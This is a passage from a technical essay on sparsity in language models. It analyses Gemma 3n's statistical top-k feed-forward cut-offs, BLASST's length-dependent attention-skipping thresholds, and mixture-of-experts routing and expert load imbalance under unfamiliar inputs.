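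However, the caption gives a target of 5% for the fitted cut-off and 8% for the exact one. In a normal distribution, these cut-offs would lie 1.645 and 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. The 5% may be a misprint. If it isn't, the match means nearly 8% of entries passed a cut-off meant for 5%, so the upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's.

### The setting in Gemma 3n

Google released Gemma 3n in June 2025 in two sizes, E2B and E4B. Both have a target sparsity of 95% in the first ten layers and 0% in all the others, according to the pages *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E2B* and *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B* in the documentation for Google's Gemma software.

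| | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 30 | 35 |
| Feed-forward units per layer | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Layers with a 95% target | first 10 | first 10 |
| Target number of active units in those layers | 410 | 819 |
| Target share of zeros over all layers | 31.7% | 27.1% |

Hugging Face's *Gemma3n*, the documentation for a widely used version of the model's software, describes the setting as the factor "used to extract the top-k activations" but doesn't give a formula for the cut-off. The calculations below assume statistical top-k, which sets the cut-off 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for a target of 95%.

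Gemma 3n does not enforce sparsity from the eleventh layer on, so the share of small activations in those layers can change with the text. The description "95% sparse" applies to fewer than a third of E4B's layers.

The two sizes also show that a unit's cut-off depends on the other units in its layer. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) explains that Google trained E2B as a smaller model inside E4B, and that developers can extract other versions with feed-forward widths between 8,192 and 16,384. Removing half of a layer's units changes the mean and standard deviation used to set the cut-off, so the same unit could be active in one version and inactive in another on the same token. The target share remains 5% in both, without new calibration.

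Google DeepMind seems to have dropped the setting from the next generation of small models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) notes that both keep Gemma 3n's per-layer embeddings, which are extra tables of token vectors for each layer, but it doesn't mention activation sparsity. Neither does the architecture summary in the model card, and E4B's published settings have no entry for it. The developers give no reason. Gemma 4 does include a mixture-of-experts model, which achieves sparsity by a different method, but it is much larger, at 26 billion parameters.

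### Which shifts the cut-off absorbs

Suppose that unfamiliar text multiplies all of a token's pre-activations by a positive number $c$ and adds a constant $b$ to each. The mean becomes $cm + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $cs$, so the cut-off becomes $c\theta + b$. An entry's distance from the cut-off is then

$$(c x_i + b) - (c\theta + b) = c\,(x_i - \theta),$$

which has the same sign as before. Exactly the same units stay active, and their outputs before GELU are all $c$ times as large.

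A change in the distribution's shape, however, can change the sparsity. The cut-off uses only the mean and standard deviation, and distributions that match on both can have very different shares of values above the cut-off.

| Distribution of the pre-activations | Share above the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% |
| Laplace (sharper peak, longer tails) | 4.9% |
| Exponential, with the long tail upwards | 7.1% |
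| Exponential, with the long tail downwards | 0% |
| 25% of entries equal to 1, the rest 0 | 25% |
| 30% of entries equal to 1, the rest 0 | 0% |

The Laplace distribution gives nearly the same result as the normal one, so longer tails on both sides need not matter much at this cut-off, but lopsided distributions matter more. The last two rows are artificial, but they show how abruptly the rule can fail. When the share of high entries grows from 25% to 30%, the mean rises enough to put the cut-off above all of them.

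### A ceiling but no floor

The 25% in the table is close to the highest share possible. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean. To see why, rescale the entries so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, and let $p$ be the share that exceeds $\lambda$. For any positive number $u$, the average of $(x_i + u)^2$ is $1 + u^2$. The entries above $\lambda$ alone contribute at least $p(\lambda + u)^2$ to that average, so

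$$p \le \frac{1 + u^2}{(\lambda + u)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $u = 1/\lambda$, which gives

$$p \le \frac{1}{1 + \lambda^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 1.645$, at most about 27% of units can be active. With the 8% target of You and colleagues, the limit is about 34%. These limits hold for every token, whatever the input, because $m$ and $s$ are the actual mean and standard deviation of the vector that the layer thresholds. The entries don't need to be normal or independent.

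This is an advantage over ReLU layers and frozen thresholds, where a sufficiently unusual token could activate every unit. In the sparse layers of E4B, no token can activate more than about 4,420 of the 16,384 units. A storage format with room for that many would never overflow, but it would be more than five times as large as one sized for the target of 819.

The number of active units can fall to zero. If half the entries are 1 and half are −1, for example, the largest is only one standard deviation above the mean, so no unit is active. The layer then adds nothing to the hidden state.

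### One large entry can silence the rest

Outliers can bring the active fraction close to that lower extreme, as in the earlier example, where one of 1,000 units had an extreme value. The outlier size needed depends on the layer's width. The table gives an example with 10,000 entries from a standard normal distribution plus one large entry.

| Size of the added entry | Cut-off | Entries that pass |
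|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 500 |
| 30 | 1.72 | 430 |
| 100 | 2.34 | 98 |
| 200 | 3.70 | 2 |
| 300 | 5.23 | 1 |

For an added entry of size $a$ among $d$ standard normal ones, the cut-off is approximately

$$\frac{a}{d} + 1.645\sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2}{d}}.$$

An outlier therefore starts to matter a lot as it approaches $\sqrt{d}$ times the size of a typical entry, which is about 91 times in E2B's 8,192-unit layers and 128 times in E4B's 16,384-unit layers.

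A large negative entry is worse. Adding −300 lowers the mean slightly but raises the standard deviation as much as adding 300 does, which puts the cut-off at about 5.17. The outlier doesn't pass, and none of the original entries is likely to, so the layer's activations are probably all zero.

Normalisation makes a single outlier of this size unlikely. E4B's hidden state has 2,048 entries, so RMSNorm scales the layer's input to a length of about 45 before applying the learned gains. If all units had weight vectors of the same length, and one aligned perfectly with the input while the rest pointed in random directions, that unit's pre-activation would be about 45 times the typical size. This would lower the active fraction only from 5% to 4%. To reach 128 times the typical size, the unit's weight vector would also have to be almost three times as long as the others.

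Several moderate outliers are more plausible than one very large one, because training makes weights vary more in some directions than in others. A hundred entries of 30 have the same total energy as one entry of 300. Adding them to the 10,000 normal entries raises the cut-off to about 5.4, which only they exceed, so about 1% of units are active. Measurements are needed to determine whether outliers like the massive activations that Szatkowski and colleagues reported in Gemma 3 27B also occur in Gemma 3n's first ten layers, and on which texts.

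You et al. describe a variant of the rule that would limit the damage from an outlier. When a model's layers are too wide for one device, each device can calculate a cut-off from its own share of the units. They consider this inferior because it doesn't give the same result as a single cut-off for the whole layer. But if four devices shared the 10,000 normal entries equally, an outlier of 300 would silence only the other entries on its own device, and about 375 of the original 500 would still pass.

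It is unclear how much a drop in the active fraction would harm the output. In short runs of about 25,000 training steps, You and colleagues found similar losses for models with 5% to 10% of units active and a higher loss at 3%. But each model had adapted to its own setting during training, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model trained at 5% falls to 1% on an unfamiliar token.

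### What a steady active fraction can hide

When statistical top-k works as intended, the number of active units carries little information about the input, because the rule pushes every token towards the same count. In the ReLU model of Cetin and colleagues, by contrast, the count varied widely with the token. Even if Finnish text doubled the spread of Gemma 3n's pre-activations compared with English, the active fraction could stay at 5%. A developer who wanted to detect unfamiliar inputs would learn more from the cut-off, or from the mean and standard deviation that determine it.

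A constant fraction of active units also doesn't guarantee constant speed. When software processes several tokens together, it must load the weights for every unit that is active on any of them. On a 16-core processor, You et al. found that processing a prompt two tokens at a time was barely faster than one at a time, because the two tokens activated mostly different units. If each token activates 8% of the units and none overlap, two tokens require the weights for 16%. If each of 64 tokens activated a random 8%, together they would require over 99%. Repetitive text such as log files may have more overlap than varied prose, so speed could differ between them even if every token activated exactly the target fraction.

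### Other languages, images and audio

Gemma 3n accepts a much wider range of inputs than the mostly English text behind the 8% result. Sanseviero and Ballantyne list text in 140 languages as well as images, audio and video. Separate encoder networks turn images and audio into vectors that the language model processes like tokens. According to Hugging Face, an image uses 256 tokens by default and an audio clip at most 188. The audio encoder produces one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound.

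These inputs are a demanding test because the sparse layers are the first ten, where a token's vector has had little processing since it entered the model. A vector from an audio encoder may give those layers pre-activations distributed quite differently from those of a common English word. Google trained the model on such inputs, but the cut-off formula assumes a normal distribution for all of them. The release post reports quality and speed but no active fractions.

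Because the weights are open, a researcher could record the fraction of neurons active for each token in the first ten layers, using English, Finnish, Python, images and speech. An average near 5% would not show that sparsity is stable, since a few tokens with almost no active neurons barely change it. The most important measurements would be the lowest single-token fractions and, for those tokens, the ratio of the largest pre-activation to the standard deviation, which would show whether outliers caused the low values.

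## Attention sparsity as the context grows: BLASST

Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head computes one weight for every token in the context, so after 64,000 tokens it computes 64,000 weights for the next token, most of them tiny. BLASST uses a threshold to skip groups of tiny weights. It lowers this threshold as the context gets longer, whereas TEAL and Prox keep their feed-forward thresholds fixed after calibration.

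### Softmax and the skipping rule

An attention head computes a query vector $q$ for the current token, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ for every token it can attend to. The score of token $j$ is $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The head then outputs the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

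Softmax is a form of normalisation. Gao and Spratling (2025) split it into a non-linear exponential and a division by the total, and they identify the division as essential to model performance. The division leaves the ratios between weights unchanged because all weights share one divisor, like the common pools described earlier. The exponential makes those ratios depend on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, but doubling the scores from (2,0) to (4,0) raises the ratio between the two weights from about 7 to about 55.

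Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so skipping anything requires a threshold. Yuan, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *BLASST*, built theirs into FlashAttention, a widely used routine that works through the earlier tokens in blocks. FlashAttention already keeps track of the highest score so far, the running maximum $m$, to prevent numerical overflow. BLASST compares it with the highest score in the current block, $\tilde m$, and skips the block if

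$$\tilde m - m < \ln \lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, the rule skips a block whose highest score is more than 6.9 below the running maximum. Suppose five blocks have highest scores of 9, 3, 10, 2 and 8. The rule keeps the second block, which is 6 below the running maximum of 9, and skips the fourth, which is 8 below the new maximum of 10. The order of the blocks affects which ones the rule skips. In the opposite order, it keeps the block with the 2, which is only 6 below the running maximum of 8, and skips the block with the 3, which is 7 below the running maximum of 10.

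The software doesn't compute the exponentials for a skipped block or multiply by its value vectors. During text generation, it also doesn't load those vectors from memory. It still has to compute every score, which limits the speed-up of the attention routine to 1.8 times, according to NVIDIA's *Accelerating Long-Context Inference with Skip Softmax Attention*. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models, includes the method under the name Skip Softmax Attention.

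### One threshold from 4K to 64K tokens

Yuan and colleagues measured the share of skipped blocks in Llama-3.1-8B at five context lengths. They compared fixed thresholds with thresholds inversely proportional to the length $L$.

| Context length | Fixed $\lambda = 0.001$, target 50% | $\lambda = a/L$, target 50% | Fixed $\lambda = 0.003$, target 70% | $\lambda = a/L$, target 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
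| 4K | 23.1% | 54.2% | 42.4% | 68.0% |
| 8K | 37.9% | 49.7% | 57.5% | 74.7% |
| 16K | 52.4% | 52.2% | 69.8% | 73.6% |
| 32K | 65.7% | 47.0% | 79.4% | 72.5% |
| 64K | 74.6% | 48.8% | 84.6% | 74.6% |

The fixed threshold meant to skip 50% of the blocks skips less than a quarter of them at 4K and three-quarters at 64K. Most of the speed gain therefore disappears at 4K. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy was stable up to 60–70% sparsity, which the model exceeds at 64K.

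BLASST reports an average error of 1.2% for the corrected threshold, but the deviations in its table average 2.2 percentage points at the 50% target and 3.5 at the 70% target. The corrected threshold is still far more accurate than the fixed thresholds, which miss by an average of 16.3 and 12.9 points.

The number of blocks the model keeps still grows with context length. When the context becomes 16 times longer, the model keeps about 5.3 times as many blocks with $\lambda = 0.001$ and about 4.3 times as many with $\lambda = 0.003$. Spark Transformer's attention caps the number of tokens, so its count would stop growing. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) found a similar growth rate with a different measure. Keeping only the $\sqrt{L}$ largest weights discarded 16.6% of the total weight at 64 tokens and 20% at 1,024, so the number of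 tokens needed to hold a given share of the weight grew slightly faster than the square root of the length.

### How the calibration works

The calibration set has about 1,000 sequences from RULER, a synthetic benchmark with tasks such as finding a planted fact in a long stretch of filler. The sequences range from 4K to 64K tokens, the same lengths as in the table, so the table does not test the formula outside its calibration range. For each length, the procedure tries a list of thresholds and keeps the one whose sparsity is closest to the target, provided the gap is within a set tolerance. It then fits $\lambda = a/L$ to the chosen thresholds, with $a$ specific to each model and target sparsity.

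NVIDIA's calibration tool fits all targets at once. NVIDIA's *modelopt.torch.sparsity.attention sparsity.calibration* gives the formula as

$$\lambda = \frac{a\,e^{bS}}{L},$$

where $S$ is the target sparsity. The tool runs the calibration set once, records the sparsity that each candidate threshold would produce on each sample, and fits $a$ and $b$ to all of these pairs.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B at a 50% target, NVIDIA lists $\lambda L$ as 16.5 in decode, when the model generates one token at a time. This gives a threshold of about 0.001 at 16K tokens and 0.00013 at 128K. In prefill, when the model reads the prompt, $\lambda L$ is 587. Part of the difference is probably because prefill software makes one decision for a whole group of queries, so it tends to keep a block that matters to any of them. Yuan and colleagues don't say which phase their table covers, but its thresholds are similar in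 size to those they report for decode.

The corrected thresholds reduce benchmark accuracy only slightly. Yuan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on RULER, the long-document benchmark LongBench, and mathematics and science questions. At about 75% sparsity in prefill, Llama's score on RULER at 32K fell from 92.3 to 91.7.

### Why the threshold has to fall

Yuan and colleagues explain the formula by normalisation. The weights add up to 1, so the average weight is $1/L$, and longer texts need proportionally smaller thresholds. This would follow if BLASST compared the weights themselves with $\lambda$. But the rule compares each block's largest weight with the largest weight so far, and the shared divisor cancels:

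$$\frac{p_j}{p_{\max}} = e^{s_j - s_{\max}}.$$

If every token had the same score, the average weight would fall 16-fold between 4K and 64K tokens, but every ratio would still be 1 and BLASST would skip nothing at either length. So we can't predict drift just from the weights adding up to 1.

If the maximum score rises with context length, the threshold would have to fall to keep sparsity constant. The maximum is likely to rise because a head compares more tokens, while the best score in a typical block of fixed size stays the same. If scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum would rise by about $0.67\,\sigma$ between 4K and 64K tokens. With $\sigma = 2$, the threshold would need to fall only 3.8-fold. The 16-fold fall given by the formula would require $\sigma$ to be about 4.2. How fast the threshold falls would therefore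 depend on the model and the text.

The running maximum may also hardly rise. Yuan and colleagues note that the first tokens of a text tend to receive high scores. If they do, the maximum is close to its final level after one block, and sparsity could rise simply because most of the added text has little to do with the current token.

The normalisation argument can work, but it needs help from one of these other accounts. Averaging the ratios over all tokens gives

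$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_j e^{s_j - s_{\max}} = \frac{1}{L\,p_{\max}}.$$

The average ratio therefore falls as $1/L$ if the largest weight stays the same as the context grows. Added tokens normally shrink every weight because they increase the divisor. The largest weight stays the same only if the top score rises enough to compensate, or if the added tokens score so low that they add almost nothing to the divisor.

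We can compare these accounts with the measurements by writing the threshold needed for constant sparsity as proportional to $1/L^c$. A steady largest weight suggests $c = 1$, while a rising one allows other values. In the table, $\lambda = 0.003$ gives 57.5% sparsity at 8K, and interpolation suggests that $\lambda = 0.001$ would give the same at about 21K. A threefold lower threshold offsets a 2.6-fold longer context, so $c$ is about 1.14. The same calculation starting from 4K and 16K gives 1.21 and 1.08. These values are close enough to 1 for the formula to work well between 4K and 64K, and every account except normalisation alone can fit them.

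Yuan and colleagues also report that on three harder RULER tasks, 75% sparsity required a threshold of about $10^{-4}$ at 8K and $10^{-5}$ at 64K, which gives a $c$ of 1.11. These thresholds are puzzling because in the table $10^{-3}$ was enough for 75% sparsity at 64K.

It is still unclear whether the maximum rises or the added text is irrelevant. Recording the running maximum at each position would settle this. Yuan and colleagues tried processing the blocks in reverse order, so that the high-scoring recent tokens came first, but they plotted accuracy against sparsity, not sparsity at a given threshold.

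Other methods provide some evidence that the rise in sparsity is not caused only by the running maximum. *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) drops tokens according to a coverage setting, without a running maximum, and also found that sparsity rose steadily with length. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) found the same in a 1-billion-parameter model that replaces softmax with entmax, a function that can output exact zeros. That model was trained on contexts of up to 32K tokens, and its average sparsity kept rising up to 128K. The pattern differed greatly between heads. Heads without positional encoding were comparatively dense at 4K and became sparse only in longer texts.

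Yuan and colleagues' error bound gives a separate reason to divide by $L$. Every skipped token has a weight below $\lambda$, so if half of the $L$ tokens are skipped, their total weight is below $L\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = a/L$, this limit is $a/2$ at any length. But when $a = 16.5$, the limit is about 8, which is too high to guarantee anything because all the weights add up to only 1.

### New tasks, code and other changes outside the formula

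Length is unusually easy to correct for because the software can measure it exactly before computing any attention. The formula does not include the text's topic, language or difficulty.

*BLASST* comes closest to testing new content in its appendix, which compares RULER tasks. For each task compared, the appendix gives the constant $a$ that produced roughly 50% sparsity in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | $a$ in prefill | $a$ in decode |
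|---|---|---|
| Find one planted fact | 920 | 4.6 |
| Find a fact among several similar ones | 1,099 | 11.4 |
| Find several values for one key | 1,012 | 11.7 |
| Answer several queries | 1,100 | 9.3 |
| List the most common words | 1,020 | 10.8 |
| Answer questions about documents | 900 | 5.4 |

Yuan and colleagues calibrated on each task separately and obtained 46% to 51% sparsity on all of them. They conclude that a single calibration on a mixture of tasks is sufficient. But a constant fitted to a task should come close to the target sparsity on that task, so these percentages are weak evidence about whether a calibration transfers to other tasks.

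The constants differ by at most 22% in prefill, which would probably shift sparsity by only two or three points. In decode, the largest is 2.5 times the smallest. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low values to retrieval tasks in which the model attends to a few specific passages. In the earlier table, tripling the threshold added between 10 and 20 points of sparsity, so using the third task's constant on the first task would overshoot the target by roughly 8 to 17 points. Calibrating on a mix of tasks would give smaller errors in both directions. All six tasks come from the same synthetic benchmark.

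Yuan and colleagues measured sparsity on code directly, using RepoQA, a test of understanding whole code repositories. Qwen3-Coder-30B skipped 64.1% of blocks in prefill and 48.4% in decode at 16K tokens, but 57.5% and 40.8% at 200K. Making both phases sparse lowered accuracy from 0.897 to 0.882 at 16K and from 0.850 to 0.838 at 200K. Yuan and colleagues don't state the target sparsity, so we can't tell how far these results were from it. If they used the same constants at both lengths, the threshold fell too fast as the context grew. NVIDIA's values for a related Qwen3 model suggest that the decode threshold at 200K was about half of what constant sparsity required, which would put $c$ near 0.7, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for Llama. The difference could be due to the model, the kind of text or the jump beyond 64K.

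NVIDIA may already be addressing this. A preview version of *modelopt.torch.sparsity.attention sparsity.calibration* replaces $L$ with $L^c$ and fits $c$ with the other constants, though it lists no fitted values. This would help with models whose sparsity changes with length at a different rate, but the calibration still wouldn't distinguish a Finnish novel from a Python repository of the same length.

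Most of the accuracy results list only the target sparsity, so they don't show whether the realised sparsity stayed stable. For Qwen3-30B-A3B at an 80% target, NVIDIA reports that the LongBench V1 score fell from 47.8 to 43.4, while Yuan and colleagues report a fall from 47.8 to 46.5. Different realised sparsities could explain the disagreement, but neither source gives them.

Training changes attention sparsity too. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that training on longer sequences made attention sparser at every evaluation length from 512 to 8,192 tokens. A developer who extends a model's context by further training should therefore recalibrate, even for short prompts.

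A small change in attention scores could affect sparsity as much as a large change in context length. If unfamiliar text made all differences between scores 10% larger, this would be equivalent to raising the threshold from $\lambda = 0.001$ to about 0.0019. At 16K tokens, it would raise Llama's sparsity from 52% to about 62%. Making the differences 10% smaller would lower sparsity by a similar amount. Engineers could check for such changes by running the calibrated model on their own documents and counting the skipped blocks at each length.

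## Mixture-of-experts routing: a fixed number of experts, a changing load

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward layer in a block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them for each token. According to Google DeepMind's model card, the open-weight Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts and selects 8 for each token, which also passes through one shared expert. Of the model's 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion are active for any one token.

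Sparsity here means the share of experts that the router selects for a token. In Gemma 4, that share is 8/128, or 6.25%, whether the token comes from an English novel or a Finnish contract. A change in the input can still alter which experts the router selects and how evenly the load spreads across all 128.

### How the router selects experts

The router stores one vector $e_i$ per expert and scores the expert by how well that vector matches the token's vector $x$. In DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the score is

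$$s_i = \text{sigmoid}(x \cdot e_i).$$

Many other models apply softmax to the same kind of products, as *RouterInterp* (2026) explains. Both functions preserve the order of the products, so they select the same experts. The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and in DeepSeek-V3 these contribute

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} s_j},$$

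where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of selected experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The software never computes the other experts, so their zeros are exact.

The rule ranks the scores instead of comparing them with a threshold, so it selects $k$ experts even when none matches the token well. With $k = 2$, it selects the first two experts for both (0.9,0.8,0.1,0.1) and (0.12,0.11,0.10,0.10). Dividing by the sum removes the overall strength of the match, so the weights $g_i$ are also nearly the same, at 0.53 and 0.47 in the first case and 0.52 and 0.48 in the second.

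The number of experts that process a token can fall below $k$ in systems that limit how many tokens each expert may process in a batch and drop the excess. In these systems, an uneven load changes the model's output as well as its speed. DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens during training or inference.

### A tripled load at a constant count

Suppose a layer has eight experts, the router selects two per token, and a batch contains 100 tokens. The router then makes 200 selections. The table shows how many each expert receives on familiar text, where the load is even, and on unfamiliar text.

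| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 200 |
| Unfamiliar text | 75 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 200 |

Every token uses 25% of the experts in both rows, but the share of tokens that use expert A triples from 25% to 75%. The average and spread of the active fraction stay the same while the set of active experts changes. If each expert runs on its own graphics processor (GPU) and the layer must wait for the slowest one, expert computation takes about three times as long on the unfamiliar text.

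A token can select each expert only once, so if each token selects $k$ of $n$ experts, the busiest expert can have at most $n/k$ times the average load. That limit is 4 in the example, 16 in Gemma 4 and 64 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which selects 6 of 384 experts. Load can therefore be more uneven in models with many small experts.

A new mix of tokens can shift the load across experts even if the router handles each kind of token as before, just as it can shift the active fraction of a ReLU model. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026) found this effect in models that accept images. An expert that receives many image tokens and few text tokens can look balanced on the training mix but become unbalanced when users send more images or higher-resolution ones.

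Gemma 4 users can choose between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image. In a prompt with 200 text tokens and one image, going from 70 to 1,120 raises the image's share of the tokens from 26% to 85%. If the router selected an expert for 2% of text tokens and 10% of image tokens, this change would raise the expert's share of all tokens from 4.1% to 8.8%. The 2% and 10% rates are invented, since the model card gives no figures on expert use.

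### Two controls during training

Without intervention, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. The older remedy is an auxiliary balancing loss, which developers add to the training objective. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that select expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. The fraction comes from a count and has no gradient, so training can reduce the loss only through the probabilities, and the loss penalizes those of the busiest experts most. With one expert per token, the loss is 1 when the load is perfectly even and $n$ when the router sends every token to the same expert with certainty.

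A strong balancing loss can conflict with the main objective, because the best expert for a token may already be busy. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) points out that the loss also makes every token change the router's vectors for all experts through $P_i$, including experts the token did not select. After training with this loss, the router's vectors were nearly three times as similar to one another as after training with a bias instead.

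DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses the bias. The router selects the $k$ experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$ but still computes the weights $g_i$ from $s_i$ alone. After each training step, the software counts the tokens $c_i$ that each expert received and compares them with the average $\bar c$:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma\,\text{sign}(\bar c - c_i).$$

At each step, this feedback rule lowers an overused expert's bias and raises an underused expert's bias by $\gamma$, however large the imbalance. Suppose $k = 1$, $\gamma = 0.001$, both biases start at zero, and a token scores 0.70 for an overused expert and 0.68 for an underused one. Each step narrows the gap by 0.002, so after 11 steps the token goes to the underused expert.

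The rule balances the load well over large samples. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced it, tested it on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In both, the busiest expert of an average layer received 4% more tokens than the mean, compared with 72% more in the smaller model and 52% more in the larger one under the auxiliary loss. Perplexity was also slightly lower with the rule, at 9.50 against 9.56 in the smaller model and 7.92 against 7.97 in the larger one.

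### What happens to the bias after training

DeepSeek turned the feedback off before pre-training ended, setting $\gamma$ to 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion tokens and to zero for the last 500 billion, about 3% of the total. The technical report describes no bias updates during use, so the biases stay fixed in the deployed router. The rule therefore cannot respond to a new kind of input after deployment, unlike homeostatic plasticity in a living fly.

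If the biases kept adapting to live traffic, the experts selected for a prompt, and therefore the answer, would depend on what other users had recently sent, which is a good reason to stop updating the biases.

Like a frozen threshold, a frozen bias reflects the text developers fitted it on. When it no longer suits the input, the number of experts stays at $k$, but the load becomes uneven. The biases may also matter more on unfamiliar text, because biases of the same size will determine more of the selections if a token's scores are closer together than usual.

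The load can shift more after training if developers balance it over whole batches rather than within each text. The bias rule balances it over a batch, which mixes many topics, so one expert can take most of the code and another most of the poetry. A sequence-wise loss balances it within each text, which discourages such specialisation. In DeepSeek's comparison of small models, the validation loss at 1 billion parameters was 2.258 with a sequence-wise loss and 2.253 with either the bias rule or a batch-wise loss. At 3 billion, the losses were 2.085 and 2.080, respectively.

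The gain thus seems to come from balancing over the batch, not from the bias itself. The drawback is that the load depends on the mix of topics, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists "domain-shift-induced load imbalance during inference" as a problem for its serving software to solve. DeepSeek-V3 still uses a very weak sequence-wise loss, with a coefficient of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects the common claim that the model has no balancing loss.

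### Expert use by domain and language

*OLMoE* (2024) describes an open model that selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, and measures the share of each domain's tokens that go to each expert. If tokens were spread evenly, every expert would receive 12.5% of them. On scientific papers from arXiv, the first expert in the first layer received nearly 100%. Tokens from C4 web pages were spread much more evenly.

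The model's balancing loss shows the same contrast. Before fine-tuning, it was 9.09 on C4, 13.85 on code from GitHub and 14.48 on Wikipedia. An even load would probably give 8, because the router selects eight experts for each token. The developers then switched the loss off while they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. The three values became 9.13, 14.85 and 14.24, so the load stayed about as uneven as before, apart from a modest rise on code. The developers suggest that the router settles early, since after 1% of pre-training up to about 60% of its selections already matched those of the final model.

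Mixtral-8x7B specialises less. It selects 2 of its 8 experts for each token, and on every domain tested it used each expert for close to 25% of tokens, the rate even routing would give. The OLMoE developers suspect this is because Mixtral's experts all started as copies of one dense model.

Some of the difference between domains may come from which tokens they contain. *OpenMoE* (2024) found weak specialisation by programming language, clearer specialisation by natural language, and very strong specialisation by token, with some tokens going to the same few experts regardless of context. In such a model, a developer could predict much of the change in load on a new domain by counting how often each token appears in it. In OLMoE's later layers, however, routing depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read.

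Two papers find that differences in routing involve a minority of experts. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) measured how much each expert's share of tokens changed from baseline text to a particular language or domain. Most shares barely changed, and a small percentage rose sharply. For Qwen3, the researchers counted an expert as specialised if its share rose by more than 30 percentage points, a high bar when the average expert in a 128-expert Qwen3 model receives 6.25% of the tokens. *What Gets Activated* (2026) also found strong specialisation in only a minority of experts in DeepSeek-MoE, Qwen-MoE and Mixtral.

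*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee", a group of experts that models use together in every domain. This challenges the idea that each domain has its own experts, but both patterns can occur in one layer. If five of the eight selected experts were nearly always the same, the other three could still change completely between poetry and code.

A separate test compares each domain's share within an expert with its share overall. A popular expert can't exceed the overall share for every domain at once, because the shares within it add up to one. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) applied this test to the domain-specific neurons inside experts. In every layer examined, each domain exceeded its overall share in some experts, so the domains were not all concentrated in the same popular experts.

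The most detailed recent load figures come from Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *ISER-MoE*. They recorded every routing decision in DeepSeek-V4-Pro as it processed prompts from five public workloads, as well as random tokens. They then divided each layer's 384 experts equally among eight GPUs and compared the busiest GPU's load with the average.

| Input | Busiest GPU's load relative to the average |
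|---|---|
| Four workloads, including exam questions and agentic coding | 1.40–1.45 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.69 |
| Random tokens | 2.00 |

Random tokens, the clearest case of input unlike the training data, produced the most uneven load, although the router still selected exactly six experts per token. But they are an extreme test and don't show how far an unfamiliar language would shift the load. The averages also don't show the large differences between layers. On the coding workload, the ratio ranged from 1.13 in the most even layer to 2.51 in the least even. No two workloads shared more than one of their five most uneven layers, so developers can't identify these layers on one workload and assume they will be the same on another.

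Grouping 48 experts on each GPU also smooths out differences in load between experts. On a mixture of the five workloads, the four busiest experts in a layer together received 13.02% of all selections on average, compared with 1.04% under even use. Each of the four therefore processed about one token in five on average.

### Copying busy experts

The load matters most when software spreads a model's experts over many GPUs, because each layer has to wait for the busiest GPU. Peng and colleagues timed one such layer on NVIDIA hardware and fitted its duration as $513 + 1051R$ microseconds, where $R$ is the ratio in the table. If $R$ rose from 1.44 to 2, the layer would take 29% longer.

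The usual solution is to copy the weights of busy experts to other GPUs and divide their tokens among the copies. vLLM's *eplb state*, part of the serving software's documentation, distinguishes a logical expert, which is part of the model, from the physical experts that hold copies of its weights. To process prompts, DeepSeek-V3 runs on groups of 32 GPUs, and each GPU holds eight of a layer's 256 experts plus one extra copy. The software uses load statistics collected in live use to choose which experts to copy, and updates the choice periodically, for example every ten minutes.

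Wei, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *UltraEP* that the load on experts often differs from that of the previous few minutes, so a schedule based on recent load can fail. In Qwen3-235B, which selects 8 of 128 experts, the busiest experts changed when traffic moved between science and coding, and also drifted from batch to batch within one domain. Copying experts to other GPUs based on earlier batches sometimes made the imbalance worse. UltraEP instead waits until the router has selected experts, then plans and sends the copies for that layer and batch. In tests that covered both training and reading prompts, it reduced the busiest GPU's relative load from 1.30–4.01 to 1.01–1.04.

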